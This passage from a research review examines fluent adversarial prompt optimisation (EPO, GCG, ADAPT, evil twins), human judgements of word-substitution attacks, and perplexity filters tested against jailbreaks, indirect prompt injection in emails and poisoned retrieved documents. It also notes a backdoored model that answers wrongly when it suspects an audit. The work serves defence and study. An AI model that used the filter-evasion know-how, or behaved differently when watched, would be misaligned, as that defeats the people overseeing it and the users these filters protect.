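| Method | Average activation | Features on which it beat standard EPO |
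|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 60% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 57% |
| Standard EPO | 3.11 | |
| GCG | 2.11 | 6% |
| Passages from the text collection | 0.85 | 4% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 3% |

All three versions of EPO clearly beat the other methods, but the evidence that the extensions improve on standard EPO is weaker. EPO-Inpainting's 60% has a 95% interval of 51% to 70%. EPO-Assist's 57% has a 95% interval of 47% to 66%, which includes an even split. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a stronger one might do better with the same feature descriptions and examples.

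The ranking changed on the stories, where GPT-4o alone beat EPO-Assist 83% of the time, though its instructions included the target word and those EPO-Assist gave GPT-4o did not. EPO-Assist beat standard EPO on 69% of the stories. In one story, a hiker "checked the weather forecast and packed extra water" before reaching the summit. EPO changed this to "checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", which made "injured" a more likely ending than "triumphant".

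Other solutions were less sensible. To make economists call a healthcare plan "rash", EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which points to the medical meaning of the word. In a sample of 20 stories, standard EPO inserted the target word itself in eight and EPO-Assist did so in two. A perplexity limit won't reliably block such shortcuts because some are good English. For example, adding "however" after a sentence about new locks changed the prediction from "secure" to "vulnerable".

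The searches mostly failed to find hidden triggers. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a password of two or three tokens. A search that changes one token at a time gets no useful signal until the whole phrase is in place. EPO also failed to recover the trigger of a model that deliberately gives wrong answers when the text suggests an audit. When Graham and colleagues trained a detector on examples of this trigger and used the detector as the target, EPO's prompts made the model answer wrongly almost every time. This suggests that the choice of target was a bigger obstacle than fluency, but training the detector requires examples of the trigger one is trying to find.

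### A fluency penalty that grows

ADAPT, the method by Cardoso and colleagues, increases the fluency penalty during the search. At step $t$, its weight is

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}}.$$

The weight starts low, reaches half its maximum at step $t_{\text{mid}}$ and then levels off. The parameter $s$ sets how sharply it rises. Users can also set a perplexity threshold below which there is no penalty. With both options, the penalty acts as a softer version of a perplexity bound that tightens over time.

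ADAPT also differs from EPO in other ways. It starts from prompts that a beam search builds from likely tokens, and it keeps three groups of prompts separate so that they don't all become minor variations of one prompt. It chooses some edits using gradients and others using the language model's predictions.

Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 sparse-autoencoder features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. It achieved a higher activation than GCG on 70% of the features, EPO on 79%, and BEAST, a beam search without gradients, on 84%. These comparisons ignore fluency, which puts EPO at a disadvantage because much of its search goes to fluent prompts with lower activations. EPO also ran for 50 rounds, compared with 300 in the original experiments.

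The results don't show whether a growing penalty is better than a constant one, because every ADAPT run in the comparison used the same settings. According to the published pseudocode, the program returns the prompt with the highest activation, whatever its perplexity. The penalty therefore affects which prompts the search explores but doesn't cap the perplexity of the final prompt.

A separate test added constant fluency penalties to GCG, with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, on 50 mostly difficult features. Higher weights led to lower activations, which counts against the idea that fluency pressure helps a search avoid dead ends, at least when applied from the start. A weight of 1 made little difference to how easily three raters could recognise the feature's pattern in the prompt. Patterns tended to be clearer in prompts that activated the feature more strongly.

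Whether a prompt needs to be fluent depends on what it is for. A researcher who wants to know what a feature responds to can often learn that from gibberish, if the key words stand out, but someone looking for situations in which a deployed model would misbehave needs text that could plausibly occur.

### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues measured the trade-off between readability and function for whole instructions in *Prompts have evil twins* (2023). An evil twin is a garbled prompt that makes a model respond much as it would to an ordinary one. Their search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" as an evil twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil".

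To find a twin, the program samples 100 responses to the original prompt $p^*$ and edits a new prompt $p$, one token at a time, to make those responses as likely as possible. The distance between the two prompts is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$d(p^*, p) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\left[\log P(r \mid p^*) - \log P(r \mid p)\right],$$

where $r$ is a response. It is zero if the model responds to both prompts in exactly the same way. The soil twin had a distance of 3.7. GPT-4, which saw the responses and guessed the prompt, suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a distance of 19.4. The readable guess probably did worse partly because it dropped the request for two ways.

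Melamed and colleagues then added a fluency penalty with weights from 0.01 to 1. Higher weights produced more probable prompts that matched the originals less well. With a weight of 0.05, the penalised search found the closer match for 30% of 100 prompts and the unpenalised search for 70%, with ties split evenly. (The loss functions printed in this paper and in *ContextBench* have the penalty's sign reversed and, as written, would reward improbable text.)

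The penalty made the prompts only somewhat more readable. One penalised twin of a question about greener cities begins "WHERE6 cantre cityzystitz divent more eco". Excluding almost half of the vocabulary, mainly tokens that don't occur in English text, also got rid of many strange characters without measurably worsening the match. Some of the oddity was therefore unnecessary for the match, but making the prompts fluent did worsen it.

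Replacing a single token with a placeholder generally changed the responses more for the twins than for the original prompts, so the remaining strange tokens do not seem to be harmless leftovers like those from ordinary over-perturbation. The twins are also not completely opaque. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied similar prompts for six models and found that experts could reliably pick out the most influential tokens afterwards.

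### Low perplexity without sense

A fluency penalty rewards low perplexity, which a reference model gives to some nonsense as well as to natural writing. That rarely matters when people score ordinary text, but a single run of EPO scores 76,800 candidates. If the model were badly wrong about one candidate in 10,000, a run would include seven or eight such mistakes by chance. There may be more in practice, because when the gradients include the fluency penalty, they point towards text to which the reference model assigns high probability.

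Shabalin and colleagues found that an early Gemma model gave high probability to word fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu" at the very beginning of a text. The fluency penalty therefore favoured these fragments, and they dominated the openings of the optimised prompts until the researchers put the usual opening of a chat in front. For a feature that responds to "quite", some of the strongest prompts consisted largely of that word. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) likewise reports optimised text that the tested model scored as fluent but that looked like nonsense to people.

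An optimised prompt with a perplexity of 50 is likely to read worse than a human sentence with the same score, because the search selected it for that score. Thompson and colleagues found that larger reference models led to prompts that were easier for people to understand. Researchers can also score the finished prompts with a language model that wasn't used in the search. This check would probably catch "maneu", which looks like a quirk of one model, but not a long string of "quite", because repetition lowers perplexity under almost any language model.

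## Human judgements of bounded and unbounded text

A perplexity bound keeps text natural only if people find the text it allows natural. No published study appears to compare how readers judge the output of the same search with and without a perplexity bound. But people have judged edited text in several studies, and some of the programs that edited it use a language model to choose or check words.

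### Thresholds set by readers

Morris and colleagues first evaluated TextFooler and an older genetic attack. For each attack and dataset, they sampled 100 successful edits and collected ten judgements of each from crowd workers. The workers saw both versions with the differences highlighted and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the edit preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). In another task, workers read movie reviews one at a time, half of them altered by TextFooler, and judged whether a computer had changed each one. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

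The team then used more ratings to choose stricter limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between whole passages, and rejected any edit in which LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found a new error. They did not limit perplexity, which LanguageTool uses only to spot commonly confused words. The table shows success rates against BERT, including rates from tests that dropped one of the three limits.

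| Dataset | Original TextFooler | All three limits | No grammar check | No passage limit | No word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long movie reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 22.9% | 74.6% |
| Short movie reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 31.2% | 69.8% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 15.4% | 44.4% | 82.7% |

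Nearly all of the fall in the attack's success rate came from the two limits on meaning. The grammar check, the closest of the three to a fluency limit, lowered the rate by less than two percentage points on every dataset. A perplexity bound might also have little effect when combined with such strict limits on meaning, because those limits already exclude most of the awkward swaps. A better search didn't help the attack much. On short movie reviews, the genetic algorithm succeeded 12.0% of the time under the strict limits, and it needed about 160 times as many queries as TextFooler's search.

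Under the strict limits, the average rating for meaning rose to about 4 on all three datasets that people judged, and workers could tell real reviews from altered ones with only 58.8% accuracy. Part of the improvement probably comes from which attacks still succeeded. Successful attacks on short reviews changed 11.1% of the words under the strict limits and 18.9% under the original ones. In a random sample of ten reviews, TextFooler succeeded on nine and the stricter version on one, the review that the classifier had initially been least sure about. In that review, TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", and the stricter version changed it to "clever traits".

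Strict limits also leave fewer texts for adversarial training. TextFooler produced 7,382 successful edits from 9,595 movie reviews, while the stricter version produced 825. Morris and colleagues added each set to the training data and trained BERT five times with different random seeds. TextFooler's edits slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, and the stricter version's edits slightly raised it. Neither set made the model significantly harder to attack, although Jin and colleagues had reported such a gain. Results varied a lot between runs, so the earlier gain may have been luck if it came from a single run. The test also can't separate the effect of the edits' quality from the effect of their number, because one set was nine times as large.

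### What makes readers suspicious

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much larger survey, with 378 participants, nine word-replacement programs and more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words from movie and service reviews. Each participant first read five edited and five unedited texts, one at a time. For each text they gave the sentiment, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed. They were then told how many changed words to find in four more edited texts, and after searching for them, they compared those texts with the originals.

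| Program | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Changed words found when readers knew the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% |
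| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% |
| All edited texts | 71.9% | 60.3% | 52.4% |
| Unedited texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | |

About 28% of the edited texts failed the validity test, but readers also disagreed with the official label for 11% of the unedited texts, so the edits can't account for the whole 28%. In the texts they suspected had been edited, participants who didn't know how many words had changed found 45.3% of the changed words.

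Texts with more changed words aroused more suspicion, but the number of changes had no measurable effect on validity or on the share of changed words that readers found. The results on suspicion and detection are consistent if one odd word is enough to make a reader suspicious. If a reader has a 30% chance of noticing each changed word, the expected share found is 30% however many there are, but the chance of noticing at least one rises from 30% with one changed word to 76% with four.

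This counts against perplexity limits that lead a search to make more edits. In the earlier worked example, the loosening schedule replaced one edit that raised perplexity a lot with four that each raised it less. If readers noticed the single edit 30% of the time, they would have to notice each of the four less than 9% of the time for the version with four edits to look less suspicious.

Participants suspected 86.8% of the edited texts whose meaning they found unclear, but 25.5% of those they found very clear. The lower rate is close to the rate for unedited text.

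The results on grammar may contain a mistake. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants saw grammar errors more often in texts they took for human than in those they suspected, and conclude that perceived errors don't make text seem less natural. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If someone counted "yes" as "has errors", the finding reverses. Participants would then have suspected 73.0% of the texts with bad grammar and 44.6% of those with good grammar. Another comparison also suggests that the answers were swapped. The programs whose texts were reported to contain errors most often were the ones that added errors least often when participants compared the texts with the originals, with a correlation of −0.91 across the nine programs. If the answers were swapped, a limit that excludes ungrammatical text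 should reduce suspicion.

### Programs that check words with a language model

In the *TextAttack* library, which supplied the programs for this survey, FGA and Kuleshov use a language model to reject unlikely replacements. FGA applies the windowed test by Jia and colleagues described earlier, and readers suspected fewer of its texts than of any other program's. Readers suspected Kuleshov's texts more often than average and found more of its changed words than of any other program's.

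Comparing FGA with IGA is more informative. Both use a genetic algorithm, take replacements from the same kind of embeddings and change at most 20% of the words, but IGA has no language-model check. Readers suspected 46.5% of FGA's texts and 59.1% of IGA's. With about 210 judgements for each program, chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The two had similar validity. This pattern is expected from a fluency limit, which should make text read better without protecting its meaning. But the programs also differ in other ways, and readers still suspected FGA's texts more than twice as often as unedited ones.

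In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) used a scale instead of a yes-or-no question. Crowd workers rated 603 movie reviews and four edited versions of each from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text without computer changes) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it).

| Version | Average suspicion | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 17% |
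| Alzantot | 2.23 | 21% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Pruthi (changes letters) | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% |

Alzantot is the genetic attack that FGA is based on, and the version in this study also checks words with a language model. It did no better than TextFooler, which has no such check. Neither differed significantly from the originals, though both differences were close to significance. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, FGA had beaten TextFooler by 15 percentage points. Part of that gap may come from their sampling. They chose texts evenly across different amounts of editing, up to 40% of the words for TextFooler but 20% for FGA, so TextFooler's texts had more changed words on average.

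The form of the question also matters. Workers gave only 27% of the edited texts a 4 or 5, perhaps because the scale let them answer "probably" human. Three workers rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same score to only 43 of them.

### A limit on predicted suspicion

Tonni and colleagues also trained a model to predict these ratings and used it as a bound. The best version of the model combined the text with other features, including a suspicion score from GPT-4, and its predictions correlated with human ratings of new texts at 0.52. They made TextFooler reject any altered text with a predicted suspicion above 2.5.

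For 23 reviews on which the ordinary program had exceeded this limit, five workers chose which of the two versions looked more like human writing. The majority preferred the bounded version in 18 cases, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.011). In one review, the ordinary program wrote "synthetic awaited" where the bounded one wrote "synthetic suspense". Average suspicion fell from 2.61 to 2.26.

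This seems to be the closest existing work to the missing comparison, because the search is the same apart from the bound. It shows that a bound on a proxy for naturalness can help with at least some of TextFooler's worst output, but not that perplexity is a good enough proxy. Even a model trained on human ratings gave wrong scores that the search could exploit. One bounded text ended with "make chan's action sequences tedium", which the model scored as less suspicious than the original "boring". Three of the five workers preferred the ordinary program's "uninspiring".

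### Names, inflections and foreign words

Some odd replacements are of kinds that a designer can identify and forbid. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025), the same three researchers studied changed names, wrong inflections and foreign words. TextFooler had replaced "the us and china" with "the us and porcelain", "technical" with "technician", and "bill" with the French "lois".

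Crowd workers compared 1,800 customer reviews with their edited versions. The changed words were in colour, and the workers rated each pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average rating was 2.82 overall, 3.12 for the 100 texts with changed names, 2.84 for the 598 with wrong inflections and 2.78 for the 22 with foreign words. Only changed names had a statistically significant effect, though 22 texts are too few to rule out an effect of foreign words. Together, the three kinds of replacement explained less than 0.5% of the variation in ratings.

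Tonni and colleagues then added constraints against all three oddities and reran the attack on the 449 texts rated 4 or 5. Ratings improved for 247 of them, and the average for the whole collection fell to 2.54. These results overstate the benefit. They used the new versions only where the rating had improved, so the average couldn't rise. They had also picked texts with poor ratings, mostly from a single worker, and a second worker might have rated the same texts better. At most 191 of the 449 contained any of the oddities, so at least 56 of the improved texts had none to remove. The new program also corrected spelling and tried extra inflections, which may account for some of these improvements. Asking workers to rate the old versions again would have shown how much of the gain was real.

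### How well automatic scores match ratings

None of these surveys reports a correlation between perplexity and human ratings. The study of graded suspicion did test eleven measures of similarity between an edited text and its original. Their correlations with suspicion ranged from −0.14 to 0.02, so even the strongest explained only about 2% of the variation. The attacks had already filtered out many dissimilar texts, which tends to weaken such correlations, but a similarity limit is evidently a poor guide to how suspicious the remaining texts look.

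In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tested a score much closer to perplexity. It measures how far an edit lowers a text's log-probability under the language model XLNet, adjusted for length. Crowd workers rated reviews of restaurants and other businesses, altered by three attacks, as natural, somewhat natural or very unnatural, with 50 texts for each attack at each strength. The paper reports good agreement between the score and the ratings but gives no coefficient. HotFlip and TextFooler did well on both, while the third attack, TYC, did badly on both.

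The score's agreement with readers across three attacks shows that it can separate good attacks from bad ones. A perplexity bound has to separate good texts from bad ones within a single search, which is harder. The two measures also differed on TextFooler's texts from the stronger attack, which readers found slightly more fluent than unedited reviews, although they scored as less fluent than their originals.

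Earlier results on whether perplexity agrees with human judgements are also mixed. Perplexity matched the order of the human grammar rankings for CLOSS and competing methods, but not for the two translation methods. Searches that optimise perplexity directly can also produce nonsense with low perplexity.

### Fluent text with a different meaning

BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE all take replacements from masked language models, which favour words that fit the surrounding text, whether or not they keep its meaning. Readers spotted a smaller share of the words changed by these programs than of those changed by any other program. But these programs also had three of the four lowest validity scores. For BAE and CLARE, readers chose the original label 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

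*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* gives the perplexity of BAE's output on five tasks. On four of them, BAE's output had lower perplexity than that of the program by Guo and colleagues, which penalises perplexity directly. On QNLI, BAE averaged 60 and the other program 124, though BAE also succeeded less often. A perplexity bound would therefore allow many of BAE's texts, including many whose meaning has changed.

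TextFooler makes this mistake too. In one film review from Morris and colleagues, it changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". The classifier's prediction switched from negative to positive, and a human reader's judgement might switch too.

Volunteers in *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) rated edited inference examples 3.6 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 3.7 for the originals, but they chose the official label for only 84% of the edited examples. Some of the mismatches are probably ordinary disagreement, as with the unedited reviews above, but fluency close to the original's didn't guarantee validity. On news stories, where the attack changed more words, fluency fell from 4.1 to 3.6 and the labels matched 77% of the time.

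### Natural text with high perplexity

Conversely, readers and language models can misclassify unusual but genuine writing as altered. Five of ten workers thought a computer had altered an unedited review that described "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue". GPT-4 gave another genuine review a suspicion score of 4 out of 5 because of the phrase "yawning with admiration". A strict bound may therefore exclude some sentences that a person could well have written.

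Perplexity and readers' judgements differ more clearly over typing errors. A single extra letter can raise perplexity sharply, as "goodd" did in the film example. But in the graded ratings by Tonni and colleagues, reviews with changed letters averaged 2.55 for suspicion, about the same as BAE's word replacements at 2.68. Typing errors are common, and a reader can attribute one to carelessness. A tight perplexity bound would reject many typing errors but accept some word replacements that readers find at least as suspicious.

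A passage can also have high perplexity because it is unlikely to follow what came before. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) describes a program that continues toxic prompts without adding more toxicity. Its text had more than twice the perplexity of a competing program's, but people rated its fluency at least as highly. A civil continuation of an abusive prompt is improbable even when it is good English, and perplexity filters can wrongly flag harmless text for similar reasons.

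## Tests of perplexity filters and other detectors

A perplexity filter works well only if adversarial texts score higher than nearly all benign ones. Most tests since 2023 have involved chatbots and assistants, where the adversarial text is usually a passage added to a request or hidden in a document.

### Setting the threshold

Calibrating a filter takes four steps:

1. Choose a reference model, often a small one because the filter has to score every input.
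2. Score a large sample of benign text of the kind the filter will meet.
3. Fix a false positive rate, the share of benign texts that the filter may wrongly flag.
4. Set the threshold at the score that only this share of the sample exceeds.

Adversarial texts come in only afterwards, to measure how many of them the filter catches.

The threshold depends heavily on the third step. The 12-token extracts described earlier average 3.7 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 1.1. If these values are normally distributed, a false positive rate of 5% gives a perplexity threshold of about 250, a rate of 1% gives 520 and a rate of 0.1% gives 1,200. Setting a threshold for a low rate also requires a large sample, because with 1,000 benign texts, a single unusual one determines the 0.1% threshold.

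The right false positive rate depends on what happens to flagged texts and on how common attacks are. Suppose a filter catches 75% of attacks and flags 1% of benign inputs. If 4% of inputs are attacks, about three quarters of its flags are correct. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, so a service that blocked every flagged input would mostly block ordinary users.

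*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows a false positive rate of up to 5% when testing for attacks that raise an automatic judge's scores for a model's answers. In the same study, 16 human annotators who knew about the possible attacks labelled 12% of untouched answers as attacked. They caught at least 95% of the answers with formulaic insertions, but only 14% of those from the most natural attack.

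Perplexity filters work best against random-looking text. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) examines fingerprints, secret prompts that let a model's owner recognise a stolen copy by its answers. A dishonest host could try to avoid recognition by refusing high-perplexity prompts. The researchers used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to measure the perplexity of real user chats and of 128 fingerprints generated by a search program. Perplexity separated the two groups almost perfectly.

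The paper also notes that perplexity is the optimal score for telling random tokens from text that follows the reference model. The reason is short. If every token in a vocabulary of size $V$ is equally likely, a particular string of $n$ tokens has probability $V^{-n}$. The reference model gives the same string a probability of $\text{PPL}^{-n}$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{V^{-n}}{\text{PPL}^{-n}} = \left(\frac{\text{PPL}}{V}\right)^n.$$

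The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the test that detects the most random strings at a given false positive rate. This test flags a string when the ratio of its probability under uniform random sampling to its probability under the reference model is high. When all strings have the same length, that means flagging those with high perplexity. The result assumes that benign text follows the reference model, and it doesn't cover adversarial text that reads like ordinary writing.

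### Odd passages in long texts

As noted earlier, a whole-text average dilutes a short odd passage. Take a 400-token email in which 390 tokens have a perplexity of 20 and ten consecutive tokens have a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the whole email is

$$\exp\left(\frac{390 \ln 20 + 10 \ln 5000}{400}\right) \approx 23.$$

No practical threshold would separate this email from a clean one with a score of 20. A filter with ten-token windows gives the unusual passage its full score of 5,000 if one window covers it exactly. If two adjoining windows each cover half the passage, each scores about 320, still far above the rest of the email.

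Windowed scoring also gives benign text more chances to be flagged. Suppose each benign window has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A 20-token message has two windows and a false positive rate of 0.2%, while a 400-token email has 40 windows and a rate of 3.9%. A threshold that works for short messages can therefore be far too strict for long documents. Either the benign sample needs to roughly match the lengths of the texts the filter will check, or the filter needs a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

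The best window size for a perplexity filter depends on the length of the high-perplexity passage. A window much longer than the passage averages it with the ordinary text around it, and a very short window can flag text because of a single rare word.

### The first filters for chatbots

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of three groups of prompts. The first contained 1,407 harmful requests, each with a string of tokens added by GCG, the search described earlier that has no fluency penalty. The second contained 79 jailbreaks written by people, and the third contained about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven datasets.

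Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All scored above 200, except a few that still ended in the search's initial placeholder text. However, some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were mostly single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, spelling mistakes or languages other than English. The earlier example "This film is goodd" would also have scored above 1,000.

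To compare filters, Alon and Kamfonas used a score that combines precision $P$, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, with recall $R$, the share of attacks that the filter flags:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)\, P R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

They set $\beta$ to 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. The best single perplexity threshold was 997. They also trained a small classifier on both the perplexity and the length of the prompt.

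| Filter | $F_2$, all attacks | $F_2$, GCG attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier with perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set. Prompt length helped because the added string made every GCG prompt fairly long, while ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were usually very short. A classifier trained this way has partly learned the typical length of one kind of attack, so it might do worse on others.

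Alon and Kamfonas concluded that false positives are a serious problem for a plain perplexity threshold, though their scores suggest that the false-positive rate was low. The threshold of 400 had an $F_2$ of 87.0% on the GCG attacks, which means it flagged at most about 270 of the roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts in the test set, or 1%. But up to 270 false alarms for 359 attacks is a lot, and attacks would probably be much rarer on a real service. By the same calculation, the classifier raised only about one false alarm.

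None of these filters worked well against jailbreaks written by people, which had perplexities similar to those of ordinary prompts. The classifier missed all 23 in the test set.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested plain and windowed filters on five chat models, using each model as its own reference model. At most 1% of the GCG prompts got past the plain filter on any model, and none got past the windowed one. The next table shows how often the filters flagged ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval collection.

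| Model | Plain filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

These false positive rates are high partly because the researchers didn't set the thresholds to control them. They set each threshold at the highest score among a set of harmful requests without added strings, so that the filter would react only to the strings. The ordinary instructions were evidently more varied than those requests. Using benign text to set the threshold instead would have lowered the false positive rate, though the filter might then have missed some attacks.

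The researchers considered it untenable to reject about one in ten ordinary requests. They suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead, or using the flags to help identify malicious users. A false alarm does much less harm with either approach.

### Counting word pairs

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) objects that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable and are hard to interpret. Its alternative uses counts of neighbouring token pairs in a very large text collection. The probability of token $b$ after token $a$ is roughly

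$$p(b \mid a) = \frac{\text{number of times } a \text{ is followed by } b}{\text{number of times } a \text{ occurs}}.$$

If "summer's" occurred 1,000 times in the collection and "day" followed it 50 times, the probability would be 0.05. The same table of counts can be used for every model under test. When a text scores badly, anyone can look up which word pairs caused the bad score and where those pairs normally occur.

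The filter scores windows of eight tokens, and its threshold lets 99.9% of benign text through. This is far more lenient than the setting that flagged about 9% of AlpacaEval instructions. The paper uses the filter mainly to compare attacks fairly. Earlier comparisons often allowed one attack to produce much stranger text or use much more computing power than another. Here every attack has to pass the same filter, and the comparison also accounts for the computing power each attack uses.

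Under this limit, attacks on recent safety-trained models succeeded less often than earlier publications had reported, so some of the earlier success had depended on text that even a lenient filter would block. Some attacks still succeeded, and searches that edit individual tokens did better than attacks in which a language model writes the whole prompt. The successful prompts tended to use token pairs that are rare in ordinary text.

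Pair counts are a crude measure of fluency because they use only one previous token. In the earlier example "the us and porcelain", the pair "and porcelain" is ordinary, and only the wider context makes it strange. But as the *Institutional Books* tests showed, pair counts can still help identify extreme values, which may be enough for a filter that only needs to block the strangest 0.1% of text.

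Attackers who know about a filter can design attacks with perplexity as low as that of benign text. Tests on text that starts out fluent are therefore more informative about current risks than tests on gibberish.

### Emails

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind study, deals with assistants that read a user's emails and calendar. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a message, hoping the assistant will follow them and, for example, send the attacker private data. The study's perplexity filter scores only the retrieved message, because the attacker doesn't control the rest of the prompt.

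The researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of benign messages and tested three automated attacks. Beam Search adds random-looking tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP produce instructions in ordinary language. The first two columns of figures in the table show how many of the adversarial emails the filter detected on two Gemini 1.5 models. The last two show the success rate of each attack's best message in a separate calendar test on Gemini 2.0, where an attack counted as a success only if it worked and the filter missed it.

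| Attack | Detected, 1.5 Flash | Detected, 1.5 Pro | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 75% | 69% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Actor Critic | 0% | 0% | 96.8% | 65.4% |
| TAP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% |

In the email tests, the filter caught most of the messages with random-looking tokens and none of those in ordinary language, as expected. The detection rates for Beam Search are rough, however, because the sample may have been very small. The exact figure for 1.5 Pro is 68.75%, which equals 11 out of 16. With a 20-token window, the filter detected 81% of the Beam Search messages with no false positives, and 90.5% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. These percentages match 17 and 19 out of 21.

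The filter detected most Beam Search messages in one test but hardly reduced the attack's success in the other. The tests differed in their models, tasks and measures. A detection rate averages over all the messages that an attack produces, while the success rate describes only the best one. If a filter catches 11 messages out of 16, the attacker can still send the most effective of the other five to many people. To stop this kind of attacker, a filter has to catch nearly every effective message.

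The fall in Actor Critic's success rate is harder to explain, since the filter caught none of its emails. Some of its strongest messages in the calendar test probably scored above the threshold, so weaker ones got through instead.

When the attacks could take the filter into account, their best success rates ranged from 62.4% to 75.0%, and two of the three did worse than before. The researchers suspect that a search gets less useful feedback from a defended system. The lower rates offer little protection in practice, because an attacker can prepare messages against an undefended model and then send them to the defended one.

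### Retrieved documents

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* tests perplexity on longer documents. The target system answers questions using documents it looks up in a collection. The attack adds a document that makes the system give a fluent but useless answer, for instance by suggesting that the sources disagree. A language model writes the document, so it is fluent from the start.

The researchers computed each document's perplexity with Llama-2-7B and measured the AUC (area under the curve) for each collection. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial document has higher perplexity than a randomly chosen benign one, so it doesn't depend on any particular threshold. An AUC of 1 means every adversarial document has higher perplexity than every benign one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, adversarial documents usually have lower perplexity than benign ones, as in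 the financial test mentioned earlier (FiQA in the table).

| Collection | Benign documents | Adversarial documents | Mean perplexity, benign | Mean perplexity, adversarial | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (general facts) | 495 | 275 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 477 | 236 | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA (financial advice) | 488 | 275 | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

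The averages can be misleading. In HotpotQA, the benign and adversarial averages are almost equal, yet the adversarial document scores higher in 76% of pairs. This can happen if most benign documents score a little below 13 and a few very high scores pull up their average. In Natural Questions, the benign scores have a standard deviation of 101, more than three times their mean, so a few extreme documents clearly affect that average strongly too.

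Even the AUC of 0.760 is too low for a practical filter. The researchers report that any threshold that caught the HotpotQA attacks would also flag many legitimate documents.

The AUC of 0.197 in FiQA is well below chance, so a filter that flagged low perplexity instead would rank an adversarial document as more suspicious than a benign one in 80.3% of pairs. The researchers object that such a filter would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages. It would probably also flag benign text written with the help of a language model, which tends to be predictable. In HotpotQA, the same rule would have an AUC of only 0.24, so the operator would need to know in advance whether the attack raises or lowers perplexity.

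### Watching for a change partway through

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for a lasting change within a prompt instead of a high score. It targets attacks that add a passage to the end of a request.

**Token entropies.** Before each token, the language model has a probability for every token $v$ that could come next. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the model is:

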